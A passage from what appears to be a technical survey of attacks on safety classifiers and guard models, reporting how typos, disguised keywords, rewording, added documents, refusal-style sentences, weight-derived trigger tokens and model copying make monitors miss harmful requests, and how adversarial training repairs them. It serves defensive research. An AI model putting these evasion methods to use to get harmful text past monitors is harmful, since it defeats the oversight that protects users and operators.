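| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 112,000 | $112 | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7 | 64.9% | 51.4% |

Some of these texts might have been misclassified without any attack, especially the Trustpilot reviews, where the original classifier was only 85.5% accurate, but the copies were clearly useful to an attacker. Copying may also be hard to prevent by looking for suspicious queries, because He and colleagues sent ordinary texts, with none of the near-duplicates that a search produces. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) found that even random sequences of words could be used as queries to copy models for several language tasks, for a few hundred dollars.

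### What hidden scores and query limits are worth

Hiding scores has little downside for an operator. It disables attacks such as TextFooler, and in tests by He and colleagues it lowered the transfer rate, the share of adversarial texts made using a copy that also fooled the original classifier, by 8 to 15 percentage points. But label-only attacks still work, and copies trained on labels were almost as accurate as those trained on scores. Adding random noise to the scores reduced transfer further only when there was enough noise to make the classifier less accurate. At the highest noise level, the transfer rate on news topics fell to 20%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 76.4%.

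Query limits are more promising for a monitor that screens a chat service, because a search sends many similar messages and the monitor flags most of them. TextFooler stops at the first success, so every earlier query about a harmful text would have raised a flag. In one test of LBA, about 71% of the versions it tried during its main search still got the correct label. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 versions of a harmful request would raise about 70 flags. Few honest users would raise that many, so the operator could slow or suspend the account long before then.

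The attacker may also find it hard to tell what the monitor decided, because a refusal could come from the monitor or from the protected model. The older experiments gave the attacker a clear label every time, so they probably understate how many queries an attack on a chat service would need.

This protection is incomplete because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and a universal trigger needs no queries from the people who use it. A limit of 50 queries per text would also be too high if label-only attacks work as well on harmful requests as they do on short film reviews.

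Publishing the weights removes most of these obstacles. Anyone who downloads a monitor can compute its gradients and scores, run as many queries as their hardware allows, and send the service only the finished text. The operator sees one unflagged message and has no record of the search. Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, can be attacked this way.

Further fine-tuning on private data restores some protection because the attacker no longer has the exact weights, but it may not restore much. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found that weaknesses in public text classifiers can pass to models fine-tuned from them. In He and colleagues' tests on news topics, misspellings fooled the target 48% to 59% of the time when the copy and the target used the same size of BERT, and 37% to 43% of the time when the sizes differed. An operator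 who starts from a less common encoder would probably be somewhat safer, particularly if it also splits text into tokens differently.

Only the small trained network in LionGuard 2 is public, so an attacker can't compute gradients for the tokens. But the attacker can buy embeddings from OpenAI and run the public network on them to get harm scores. Each query costs a little money, and the operator of the service never sees it. Hiding the scores or limiting queries to the service would not stop this attacker, so results from attacks that use scores, such as TextFooler, are the right comparison for this kind of monitor.

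## How safety classifiers fared under the same alterations

The predictions so far are about small monitors, but researchers have mostly tested guard models, which are larger and were trained on far more text. Only one of the studies below tested a fine-tuned encoder, and that study used random noise. Most tried a handful of fixed alterations instead of searching for the most damaging one, so an attacker who searches should cause more failures than these studies found.

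### Misspelled and disguised words

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the broadest test. They compared 15 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: 13 guard models and a general Mistral chat model with two prompts. Each model judged 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, before and after several kinds of alteration.

Software picked out the keywords in each prompt and made one random typo in every keyword. Four versions each used one kind of typo (a dropped, added, replaced or swapped letter), and a fifth mixed them. Other programs disguised the keywords more heavily, for example with spaces or look-alike symbols. The researchers also rewrote each unsafe prompt by hand in indirect language, and used a model's weights to search for a single token that would change the model's verdict when added to a prompt. The table shows the share of unsafe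 prompts that the models missed.

| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 8B | Ten other models | Four Granite Guardian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0–28% | 0–1% |
| One kind of typo | 6–13% | 1–43% | 0–4% |
| Worst typo for each prompt | 20% | 24–56% | 0–5% |
| Worst disguise for each prompt | 32% | 30–69% | 0–7% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | 21–51% | 3–9% |
| One token found with the weights | 54% | 15–97% | 8–41% |

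In the two "worst" rows, a prompt counts as missed if at least one alteration of that kind got it past the model.

The average false negative rate rose from 9% to 42% with the worst of five typos, excluding IBM's Granite Guardian models, which behaved differently. This fits the prediction that a few character edits would seriously harm performance. *Adv-BERT* (2020) had also found BERT especially sensitive to typos in informative words, and keywords are usually informative.

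With a typo in every keyword, Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 19% of the prompts it had previously caught. BERT did worse in 2019, when one typo per review changed its classification of 49% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. But the 2019 attacker tried every allowed edit, while the attacker on Llama Guard made only five random attempts, so the comparison overstates Llama Guard's relative robustness.

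The results for added letters suggest how much it matters whether the attacker can choose the typo. Added letters did the most damage in 2019, when the attacker could pick the worst one. Here a program added one random letter to each keyword, and this did the least damage of any kind of typo to Llama Guard 3 8B, at 6%. It also did the least damage, or tied for the least, to the ten other models outside the Granite family.

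### Why failures cluster

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 11%, 6%, 13%, 9% and 8% of the unsafe prompts in the five typo tests. If these failures had been independent, the share of prompts with at least one failure would have been

1 − (0.89 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92) ≈ 0.39

The actual share was 20%. The five tests produced 47 failures on only 20 prompts, so the same prompts kept failing. Both 20% and 39% are well above 13%, the highest rate in any single test. An attacker with five attempts will therefore succeed more often than trying one typo per prompt would suggest, but less often than multiplying the separate rates together would suggest.

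The effect of a sixth or a fiftieth attempt is harder to predict. The numbers would fit a set of 21 prompts that each fail 45% of the time and 79 that never fail, in which case more random typos would make almost no other prompts fail. Real prompts surely vary more, so the total would probably keep rising slowly. The sample of 100 prompts is also small, so a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%.

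Encodings that the protected model can read and the classifier cannot are generally missed.

### Guard models that treat misspelling as a sign of harm

The Granite Guardian models caught at least 95% of the unsafe prompts even with the worst typo for each. They also flagged 7% to 62% of the misspelled safe prompts, depending on the model and the kind of typo, compared with 1% to 3% of the same prompts without typos. None of the other models flagged more than 3% of the misspelled safe prompts.

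Misspelling seems to raise these models' harm scores whatever the text is about, so misspelled harmful prompts stay above the threshold and some misspelled harmless ones cross it. When keywords contained look-alike symbols, the Granite models flagged at least 99% of the unsafe prompts, but also 92% to 99% of the safe ones. A filter that blocked every message with such symbols would have done as well.

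The robustness to ordinary typos is only partly false. With swapped letters, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged 96% of the unsafe prompts and 10% of the safe ones, a difference of 86 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 91% and 0%, a difference of 91 points. Both models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they differed mainly in which errors they made. A lower threshold for Llama Guard might have given it a balance of errors similar to Granite Guardian's.

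An operator would notice the false alarms quickly. If 5% of ordinary messages contain a misspelled keyword and a monitor flags 10% of those, misspellings alone would cause it to flag 0.5% of all traffic. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of traffic in production for all reasons combined.

Bassani and Sanchez did not rewrite any safe prompts in indirect language, so the Granite models' low miss rates on indirect wording could come from better understanding or from the same general tendency to flag unusual text.

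### Random noise on a small monitor

The one direct test of a small monitor is in Polish. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) compared HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT, with Llama Guard 3 8B after fine-tuning both on the same data. The test set had 700 harmful and 200 harmless texts, mostly replies from chat models. A program made a noisy copy of the set by applying between 1 and 20 random alterations to each text, including typing errors, missing accents and mistakes typical of scanning software.

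The table gives F1 for telling safe texts from unsafe ones. The researchers calculated F1 separately for each class and averaged the two.

| Training data | HerBERT, clean | HerBERT, noisy | Llama Guard 3 8B, clean | Llama Guard 3 8B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,487 hand-labelled Polish texts | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| The same, plus 8,029 translated texts | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.789 |
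| The same, plus 135,497 more | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.938 | 0.814 |

The encoder lost between 0.01 and 0.06, while Llama Guard, a much larger model, lost about 0.10 to 0.12. The comparison favours the encoder, because its makers trained it specifically on Polish, which is not one of the eight languages Llama Guard supports. Even so, the result is good evidence that a small monitor can handle noisy text in the language it was built for.

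The extra training data made HerBERT slightly better on clean texts and worse on noisy ones. This may be because most of that data was machine-translated, and translated text contains few typing errors. An operator who compared the three versions on clean text alone would have chosen the least robust one.

Since the average covers both classes, the loss could come from missed harm, false alarms or both. HerBERT's small losses confirm the prediction about random typos, but they are weak evidence about edits chosen by an attacker, which did far more damage than random ones in the TextBugger experiments. The prediction about chosen edits remains untested on a small monitor.

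### Swapped words

Researchers have hardly tried classical word substitution on guard models. Word swaps chosen with gradients succeeded against BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers on 33% to 69% of texts, but none of the studies here tested a guard model with that kind of search or with one like TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports the closest test, of a defence that combines language-model agents with a store of known attack prompts. A language model replaced words in 1,440 attack prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the prompts no longer resembled the stored ones. The table shows how many prompts got past the agent that checks inputs, and how many then got a harmful answer from the protected model.

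| Prompts | Passed the input check | Got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| After synonym replacement | 3.3% | 1.4% |

Replacing words made the attacks less successful at both stages. About 71% of the original prompts that passed the check got a harmful answer, compared with 42% of the altered prompts that passed. The paper suggests that the replacements weakened whatever had made the prompts effective, which fits the earlier suspicion that word swaps often damage the request itself. Few other results include the protected model's answer to an altered text.

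This is weak evidence, though, because the search targeted the store of known attacks and stopped as soon as a prompt no longer matched. A search that used the input check's own verdicts might well have got more prompts through.

### Rewording

Rewording a request caused more failures than misspelling it for several guard models. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 20% of the unsafe prompts with the worst typo and 32% in indirect language, even though each prompt was reworded only once. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the rewrites themselves because automatic methods often changed the meaning, a problem the older paraphrase programs also had.

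Pinneri and Louizos wanted to make guard models more consistent, so they measured how much verdicts changed between versions of the same reply. The versions included the ordinary paraphrases described earlier and rewrites in Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Of the replies that a guard model had rated clearly unsafe, 20% to 85% had at least one version that it rated safe. Similar style changes had often fooled BERT in 2021.

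Style also caused false alarms. Between 6% and 49% of the clearly safe replies had at least one restyled version that the guard model rated unsafe, compared with fewer than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. These flips don't help an attacker, but they show that unusual style can shift the models' ratings in either direction.

Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning, since the language model that filtered them did only moderately well on a standard set of sentence pairs. People had rated 64% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent at least 4 out of 5 for similarity. Counting only the model's most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then accepted fewer than 7% of the pairs that people had rated that highly.

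The researchers then fine-tuned the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply roughly the same score. They did not train on the four unusual styles, but the share of clearly unsafe replies that flipped in those styles fell to between 17% and 37%. Clearly safe replies flipped more often for three of the six models.

A larger study, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), seems at first to contradict these findings. It tested 19 models that decide whether an agent's next action is safe, and altered the user's request in six ways, including random typos, word-level changes and a human paraphrase. In general-purpose models, these alterations changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than changing only the request's spacing did. In models built specifically to check agents, the difference was at most 3.5 points.

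In this test, however, the harmful part of the input did not change. The models judged an action, such as a payment or an email, and only the description of the user's task varied. The most accurate model gave the same verdicts without seeing the user's request. The study therefore shows that ordinary variation in the surrounding text does little harm to performance, but not that the models would catch a reworded harmful request.

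Translation mattered more. Some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed more attacks when the request was in another language, and the worst of them missed 7.4 percentage points more when it was in Amharic.

Lowering the threshold to catch more paraphrases would also flag more harmless prompts. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi gave five classifiers paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of them. The rewording may not have caused these false positives, because the prompts came from collections that researchers had built to provoke them. Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of its paraphrases. False positives fell to 11–23%, but detection on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

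### Added documents

Many chat services look up documents related to a question and give them to the model with the question. A safety classifier that checks the combined text must then find a short request among several paragraphs, much like in the padded messages that fooled older classifiers.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models prompted to act as guards, using 6,795 harmful requests. Adding five related Wikipedia passages changed 3% to 24% of the verdicts on requests, or 10.9% on average. About 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the average false negative rate rose by about 7 percentage points.

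The researchers also had the models judge replies, with and without the passages in view. The verdict changed in 5% to 15% of cases, with an average of 8.4%. They checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

These failure rates are lower than those for padding in older work, but no one had chosen the passages to cause errors. The pattern is also different, with a single passage causing most of the changes and additional ones making only a modest difference to the total. In a classifier that averages over tokens, each extra passage should dilute the harmful words further. A guard model can give some words much more weight than others, so simple dilution is probably not the main cause.

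Longer padding still made the errors worse for some models. With one added passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts on requests were for the worse, compared with 95% with ten passages. Related passages also tended to affect the models slightly more than random ones, especially when the models were judging replies. Asking the OpenAI models to reason for longer, or telling the guards about the added passages, helped only a little.

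A small monitor that averages may well do worse than these models, but the only evidence so far is that Google DeepMind's averaging probe failed on very long prompts.

### Added phrases and tokens

The universal triggers of 2019 worked partly because some words appeared almost entirely with one label in the training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found the same weakness in guard models that check replies. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "harmless". A guard model can therefore learn to treat refusal language as a sign of safety, even when harmful material follows it.

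The researchers added one refusal-style sentence to each of 282 harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted a failure if any of them turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

| Guard model | Harmful replies caught before | Lost after a refusal sentence | Lost after an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
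| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The losses are percentages of all the harmful replies. As a share of only the replies it had caught before, WildGuard's loss was 56%. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, which is imbalanced in a similar way to GuardReasoner's training data. The Nemotron model was trained on a dataset with a wider range of safe replies, and a refusal sentence made it miss hardly more harmful replies than an unrelated sentence did.

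This is some of the clearest evidence that an older weakness persists, because the unrelated sentences rule out a general effect of added text. The training data also differed in other ways, so the cause is a little less certain. Feng and colleagues reduced the average failure rate of seven guard models from 16.4% to 3.4% by switching off a few internal components.

An attacker who has a model's weights can also search for text to add to a prompt. In tests by Bassani and Sanchez, the models missed an average of 44.5% of prompts with one token found this way, compared with 7% of the unaltered prompts. With four tokens, the average was 96%. The Granite models still missed 93% to 100% of the prompts with four added tokens, even though IBM had trained them on examples from the same kind of search.

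The universal triggers of 2019 were similarly short, but each had to work on many reviews, while the search against guard models could look for a token that suited a given prompt.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A classifier may do well on a public test set only because it trained on similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

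Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A model that rarely flags anything would therefore score much better on the public set. The last two columns below correct for this by estimating how many harmful prompts each model caught, assuming its accuracy on harmless prompts was the same in both sets.

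| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The drop is real for the first three models. For Llama Guard 3 8B, nearly all of the apparent 26-point drop comes from the two sets' different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts. This model did badly on both sets, although it caught 99 of the 100 clearly unsafe prompts in the Joint Research Centre study. Most of Young's public prompts were attempts to trick a chat model, so they were much harder to recognise.

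Young suspects that some models had trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts may just be harder. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to work, and many present a harmful request as business or research.

Bassani and Sanchez made a cleaner comparison by putting the same unsafe requests into a published template that surrounds a request with fiction, and then into a reworded version with the same logic. With the worst variant for each request, the Granite models missed 0% to 2% of the requests in the original template and 29% to 98% in the reworded one. Most of the models also flagged nearly every safe request in the original template. They had apparently learned to recognise the template itself, so its published wording was a poor test of how well they would handle new wording.

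### Predictions and outcomes

The table lists each older family of attacks alongside its effect on safety classifiers. The last column rates the evidence about safety classifiers in general. The evidence about small monitors is weaker in almost every row.

| Older family | Prediction | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen misspellings | A few edits cause many misses | Average misses rose from 9% to 42% on 11 models; four others caught nearly everything but raised many false alarms | Moderate: 15 models, but only 100 unsafe prompts and five random typos for each |
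| Random misspellings | Much less damage | F1 fell by 0.01–0.06 for an encoder and 0.10–0.12 for a guard model | Limited: one study, in Polish |
| Spacing and look-alikes | Many misses unless the operator cleans the text | The same 11 models missed 30–69% with the worst disguise | Moderate for the misses; no test of cleaning |
| Word substitution | More misses, but often a damaged request | 3.3% of altered prompts passed one defence and 1.4% got a harmful answer | Weak: no search against a guard model's own verdicts |
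| Paraphrase and style | Many misses, but fewer where particular words give the harm away | The 11 models missed 21–51% with indirect wording | Moderate for the misses; no test of the role of particular words |
| Padding | Many misses, increasing with length | Documents changed 3–24% of verdicts on requests, mostly after the first one | Good for guard models; one probe for classifiers that average |
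| Phrases tied to one label | A familiar phrase hides the harm | Nine guard models lost 5–38% of harmful replies | Good: unrelated sentences served as a control |
| Triggers found with the weights | A few tokens defeat the classifier | One token deceived 15 models 44.5% of the time on average | Good for models with public weights |
| Transfer from a substitute | Partial success, higher between similar encoders | No result | None |

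## Training on attacked examples and other repairs

The most direct repair for these failures is adversarial training, in which a developer trains a classifier on attacked examples that carry their correct labels. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Attack the current classifier, using texts from its training set.
2. Add each altered text that fools it to the training set, with the original text's label.
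3. Train the classifier again on the larger set.
4. Attack the new version, and continue until attacks rarely succeed or further rounds stop helping.

The last step is necessary because retraining can create new mistakes while it removes old ones, so the texts that fooled the first version don't reliably predict which texts will fool the next.

As a formula, the aim is to find the weights *θ* with the lowest value of

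average over training texts (x, y) of [ max L(x′, y; θ) over all x′ in the perturbation set of x ]

The part in brackets picks the altered version on which the classifier does worst, measured by the loss *L*. Training then lowers the loss on that version. In practice, an attack supplies the worst version it can find.

Attacking a whole training set takes a lot of computation. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a one-sentence film review, so attacking 9,000 training reviews would take about 1.5 million runs of the classifier. Attacking the 120,000 news items in AG News, at 357 queries each, would take about 43 million. The shortcut that takes the least computation is to attack once, add the successful attacks to the training set and retrain once. Attacking again after every round follows the loop more closely, but each round takes about as much computation as the first.

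Other methods shift the word vectors inside the classifier during training instead of altering the text. FreeLB, from 2020, moves the vectors a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and trains the classifier to give the shifted text its correct label. If the invented vector for "contrived" from earlier, (1, 2), has the gradient (0.5, −1), a step of length 0.1 moves it to about (1.04, 1.91). No word has that vector, but the classifier can still process it. FreeLB needs a few gradient computations per text instead of hundreds of queries. ASCC, from 2021, allows only blends of a word's vector with those of its synonyms. A blend of 70% "contrived" (1, 2) and 30% "engineered" (2, 1) would be (1.3, 1.7).

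An operator who buys embeddings from another company can't use FreeLB or ASCC, because both need the embedding model's gradients. The operator can still add attacked texts to the training data and quickly retrain a small network on top of the embeddings.

Attacked texts also need checking before they go into the training set. Word swaps often change a text's meaning, and the loop gives every altered text the original's label. If a swap makes a harmful request harmless, training on it as "harmful" teaches the monitor to raise false alarms.

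### Results on the older classifiers

A single round of retraining helped BERT only slightly. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler on the training sets for one-sentence film reviews and SNLI, added the texts that had fooled BERT, and trained BERT again from scratch. When they attacked it with TextFooler again, its accuracy was 18.7% on film reviews, up from 11.5%, and 8.3% on SNLI, up from 4.0%. TextFooler also had to change more words in the film reviews, 21.0% on average, up from 16.7%. They called the experiment preliminary.

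Pruthi and colleagues similarly found that further training on misspelt reviews barely helped BERT. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) also tested adversarial training, using SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. After the training, TextFooler failed on 5.7% of the texts, up from 4.8%. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, failed on 10.1%, down from 18.6%, so the retrained classifier was easier to fool with misspellings than the original.

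It was hard to tell which defence worked best, because each paper set its own limits on the attacker. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences on BERT under common limits. The attacker could try up to 50 replacements per word and change up to 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a full film review. Its total queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words. Defences that used synonyms had to take them from a different source than the attacker did. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

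| Training method | News, no attack | News, TextFooler | Film reviews, no attack | Film reviews, TextFooler | Film reviews, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked examples added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

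FreeLB++, the researchers' own variant of FreeLB, came first against TextFooler on both tasks. On news, adding attacked examples to the training data came second, and RanMASK, which classifies many copies of a text with random words masked, came third at 37.9%. The other methods scored between 24.8% and 37.5%. On film reviews, however, adding attacked examples did much worse than FreeLB.

Unlike FreeLB, FreeLB++ doesn't limit how far the vectors can move. The usual limit is a distance of about 0.01. In the invented example, "engineered" is 1.41 away from "contrived", so a classifier trained within that limit would never be trained on anything close to a real word swap. When Li and colleagues varied the limit in a separate test on news, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with a limit of 0.01, 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with none. More steps also helped, up to about 30. After that, the shifted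 texts probably had too little in common with real ones.

FreeLB++ was not the best defence in every test. Against BERT-Attack on news, it reached 41.8%, below FreeLB's 43.9%. Even in FreeLB++'s best results, TextFooler succeeded on about half of the texts.

Defences built on synonyms did much better when they used the same synonym list as the attacker. ASCC's accuracy on news rose from 28.2% to 39.0%, and DNE, a similar method, rose from 28.7% to 44.9%. A real attacker won't use the defender's list, so the lower figures are the right ones for planning.

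### Robustness that comes from overconfident scores

A classifier can also appear robust because an attacker can't tell from its scores which words matter. Suppose that a film review has a raw score *z* of 2.59 for "positive", which the usual formula turns into a score of 0.93. When the attacker deletes a word, *z* falls to 2.00 and the score to 0.88, which shows that the word matters. If the developer multiplies every *z* by 100, the two raw scores become 259 and 200, and a computer rounds both final scores to exactly 1. The attacker can no longer see that the word matters, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes, because multiplying *z* by a positive number never changes its sign, which determines the label.

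Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with DeBERTa, a more recent encoder, on one-sentence film reviews. DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 17.8%. An overconfident copy that gave every text the same label as the original reached 54.4%. The researchers then scaled the copy's raw scores back to a sensible range, attacked that version, and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident copy. Its accuracy fell to 17.8%, the same as the original's.

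Developers can cause the same effect by accident. One recent form of adversarial training includes a step that scales gradients to a standard length, and this step made the classifier almost 100% confident in every answer. Raina and colleagues tried four training methods that used it. Accuracy under TextFooler was 47% to 58% before they rescaled the scores, and 15% to 19% afterwards. One of the four methods was ordinary training plus the scaling step, with no adversarial examples.

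Anyone who reports a gain from adversarial training should therefore rescale the scores before running an attack that uses them. This is usually done by dividing every *z* by a temperature *T*, chosen so that the classifier's confidence on ordinary labelled texts matches how often it is right. Li and colleagues published their comparison three years before this warning, so some of the gains they reported might shrink after rescaling.

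Counting votes can also hide the scores from an attack. SAFER, another defence that Li and colleagues tested, classifies many copies of a text, each with random synonyms swapped in. Its accuracy on news under TextFooler was 31.8% when they averaged the copies' raw scores and 78.6% when they counted each copy's label as one vote. They attribute the difference to the attack no longer having scores to guide it. An attack that uses only labels would be a fairer test of a voting classifier.

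### Repairs to toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared three repairs on toxicity classifiers, which are closer to small monitors than sentiment classifiers are. They used BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets. Jigsaw contains human-written comments, 7.9% of them toxic in the natural mix. ToxiGen contains statements a language model wrote about minority groups, roughly half of them toxic.

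One repair needed no retraining and worked by switching off attention heads, the units through which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. Both encoders have 144 heads, with several in each layer. The researchers set each head's output to zero in turn, then switched off the two whose removal corrected the most attacked texts. For comparison, they retrained the classifiers, either with word vectors shifted one step along the gradient or with one attacked text added for every three ordinary ones. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered texts, then on attacked texts.

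| Classifier and dataset | No repair | Two heads off | Shifted vectors | Attacked texts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

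By these figures, switching off heads is the best repair on Jigsaw, and adding attacked texts to the training data is the best on ToxiGen. According to the researchers, this is because the Jigsaw classifiers depend heavily on one head, while the ToxiGen classifiers depend on many.

Accuracy on attacked texts starts near zero because the test used only texts that had already fooled the unrepaired classifier. The second number in each cell is the share of these texts that the repaired classifier labels correctly. The study reports no new attack on the repaired classifiers. Such an attack would probably find other texts that fool them, which these figures don't include.

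Most of the earlier successful attacks on BERT with Jigsaw data changed harmless comments so that the classifier labeled them toxic. A repair can correct these errors by making the classifier less likely to flag comments in general.

Switching off attention heads seems to have done that on Jigsaw. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test with different shares of toxic comments. The table shows the changes for RoBERTa, in percentage points.

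| Share of toxic comments | Accuracy lost on unaltered texts | Accuracy gained on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 87.1 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 36.9 | 9.9 |

The results lie almost on a straight line. Extending it to 100% suggests that the repaired classifier would miss about 41 points more of the ordinary toxic comments and catch almost none of the disguised ones. By the same calculation, BERT would miss about 21 points more of the ordinary comments and also catch almost none of the disguised ones. The repair that looked best on Jigsaw would therefore make a monitor much worse. Switching off heads did better on RoBERTa with ToxiGen, where it would catch about 40% of the disguised toxic statements without missing more of the ordinary ones.

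Adding attacked texts to the Jigsaw training data lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered comments by 6.1 points and RoBERTa's by 10.9 points. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right on 92.1% of these comments, more often than either retrained model. Only 7.9% of the comments are toxic, so missed toxic comments can't explain all the errors. The retrained BERT must have flagged at least 3.7% of the harmless comments, and RoBERTa at least 9.3%. Most monitors have to keep that rate at 1% or below. A higher threshold would remove some of these false alarms, but the models would again miss some of the attacked texts.

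Shifting word vectors barely reduced accuracy on unaltered text, but the results on Jigsaw were unstable. The table shows the best of ten rounds of training. One round after each model's peak, accuracy on attacked texts had dropped from 42.7% to 10.9% for BERT and from 69.0% to 12.4% for RoBERTa. A developer who saved only the last version would have lost most of the benefit.

### Attacks left out of training

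Attackers can use methods that the defender did not train on. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on texts altered by DeepWordBug, then attacked it with DeepWordBug and three programs that replace whole words. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with another training method in the last column.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug examples | High training temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
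| None | 89.0 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 26.1 | 31.5 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 22.4 | 26.8 |
| BAE | 31.4 | 34.7 | 35.8 |

Training on misspellings added 17 points against misspellings but only 3 to 6 against word swaps. The method in the last column used no attacked texts. It divided every raw score by 200 during training, so the classifier had to learn raw scores that were much further apart to give confident answers, and an attacker had to push them further. The gains were modest and remained after rescaling. Against word swaps, they were larger than those from training on DeepWordBug examples.

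Two recent studies of guard models report far better results on attacks left out of training. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small guard models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, to protect agents that carry out tasks on websites. The guards look for instructions planted in a page to mislead the agent. After training on about 177,000 examples, the guards went through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, a language model wrote new attacks, using a record of what had worked and failed. A second model discarded attempts that were implausible or no longer malicious, which deals with the problem of wrong labels. The guard then trained on the attacks that had got past it.

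The researchers then tested the guards with a separate attack program on 1,700 samples from 13 datasets. The tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, had nothing to do with websites. Attacks succeeded on 3.2% of samples against the smaller guard and 3.1% against the larger one. They succeeded on 46% against the DataSentinel defence, and on 92% against both PromptArmor and Meta's first Prompt Guard, a small encoder.

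It is hard to say how much of this comes from the loop, because the other defences also hadn't trained on the 177,000 examples. One test in the study, which used attacks aimed at the guard instead of the agent, isolates the effect of a training set more clearly. Without training on such attacks, the two guards caught between 17% and 100% of them, depending on the test. With 10,500 examples in training, they caught them all. The test prompts were new but of the same general kind as the training examples, so this result covers only familiar kinds of attack. False alarms stayed rare, at about 0.25% of 7,605 ordinary steps by a web agent.

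Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, separated familiar attacks from left-out ones more strictly. The attacks add text to a harmful request so that the guard judges something harmless instead. The repair trains Shieldstral, Mistral's three-billion-parameter guard model, towards this target score for a message *c* made up of segments *s*:

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max f₀(s) over all segments s )

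Here *f₀* is the original guard's score for a text with no attack around it. If the request alone scores 0.98, the added text 0.01 and the whole message 0.03, the target is 0.98. So the guard learns to score a message at least as high as its most harmful part.

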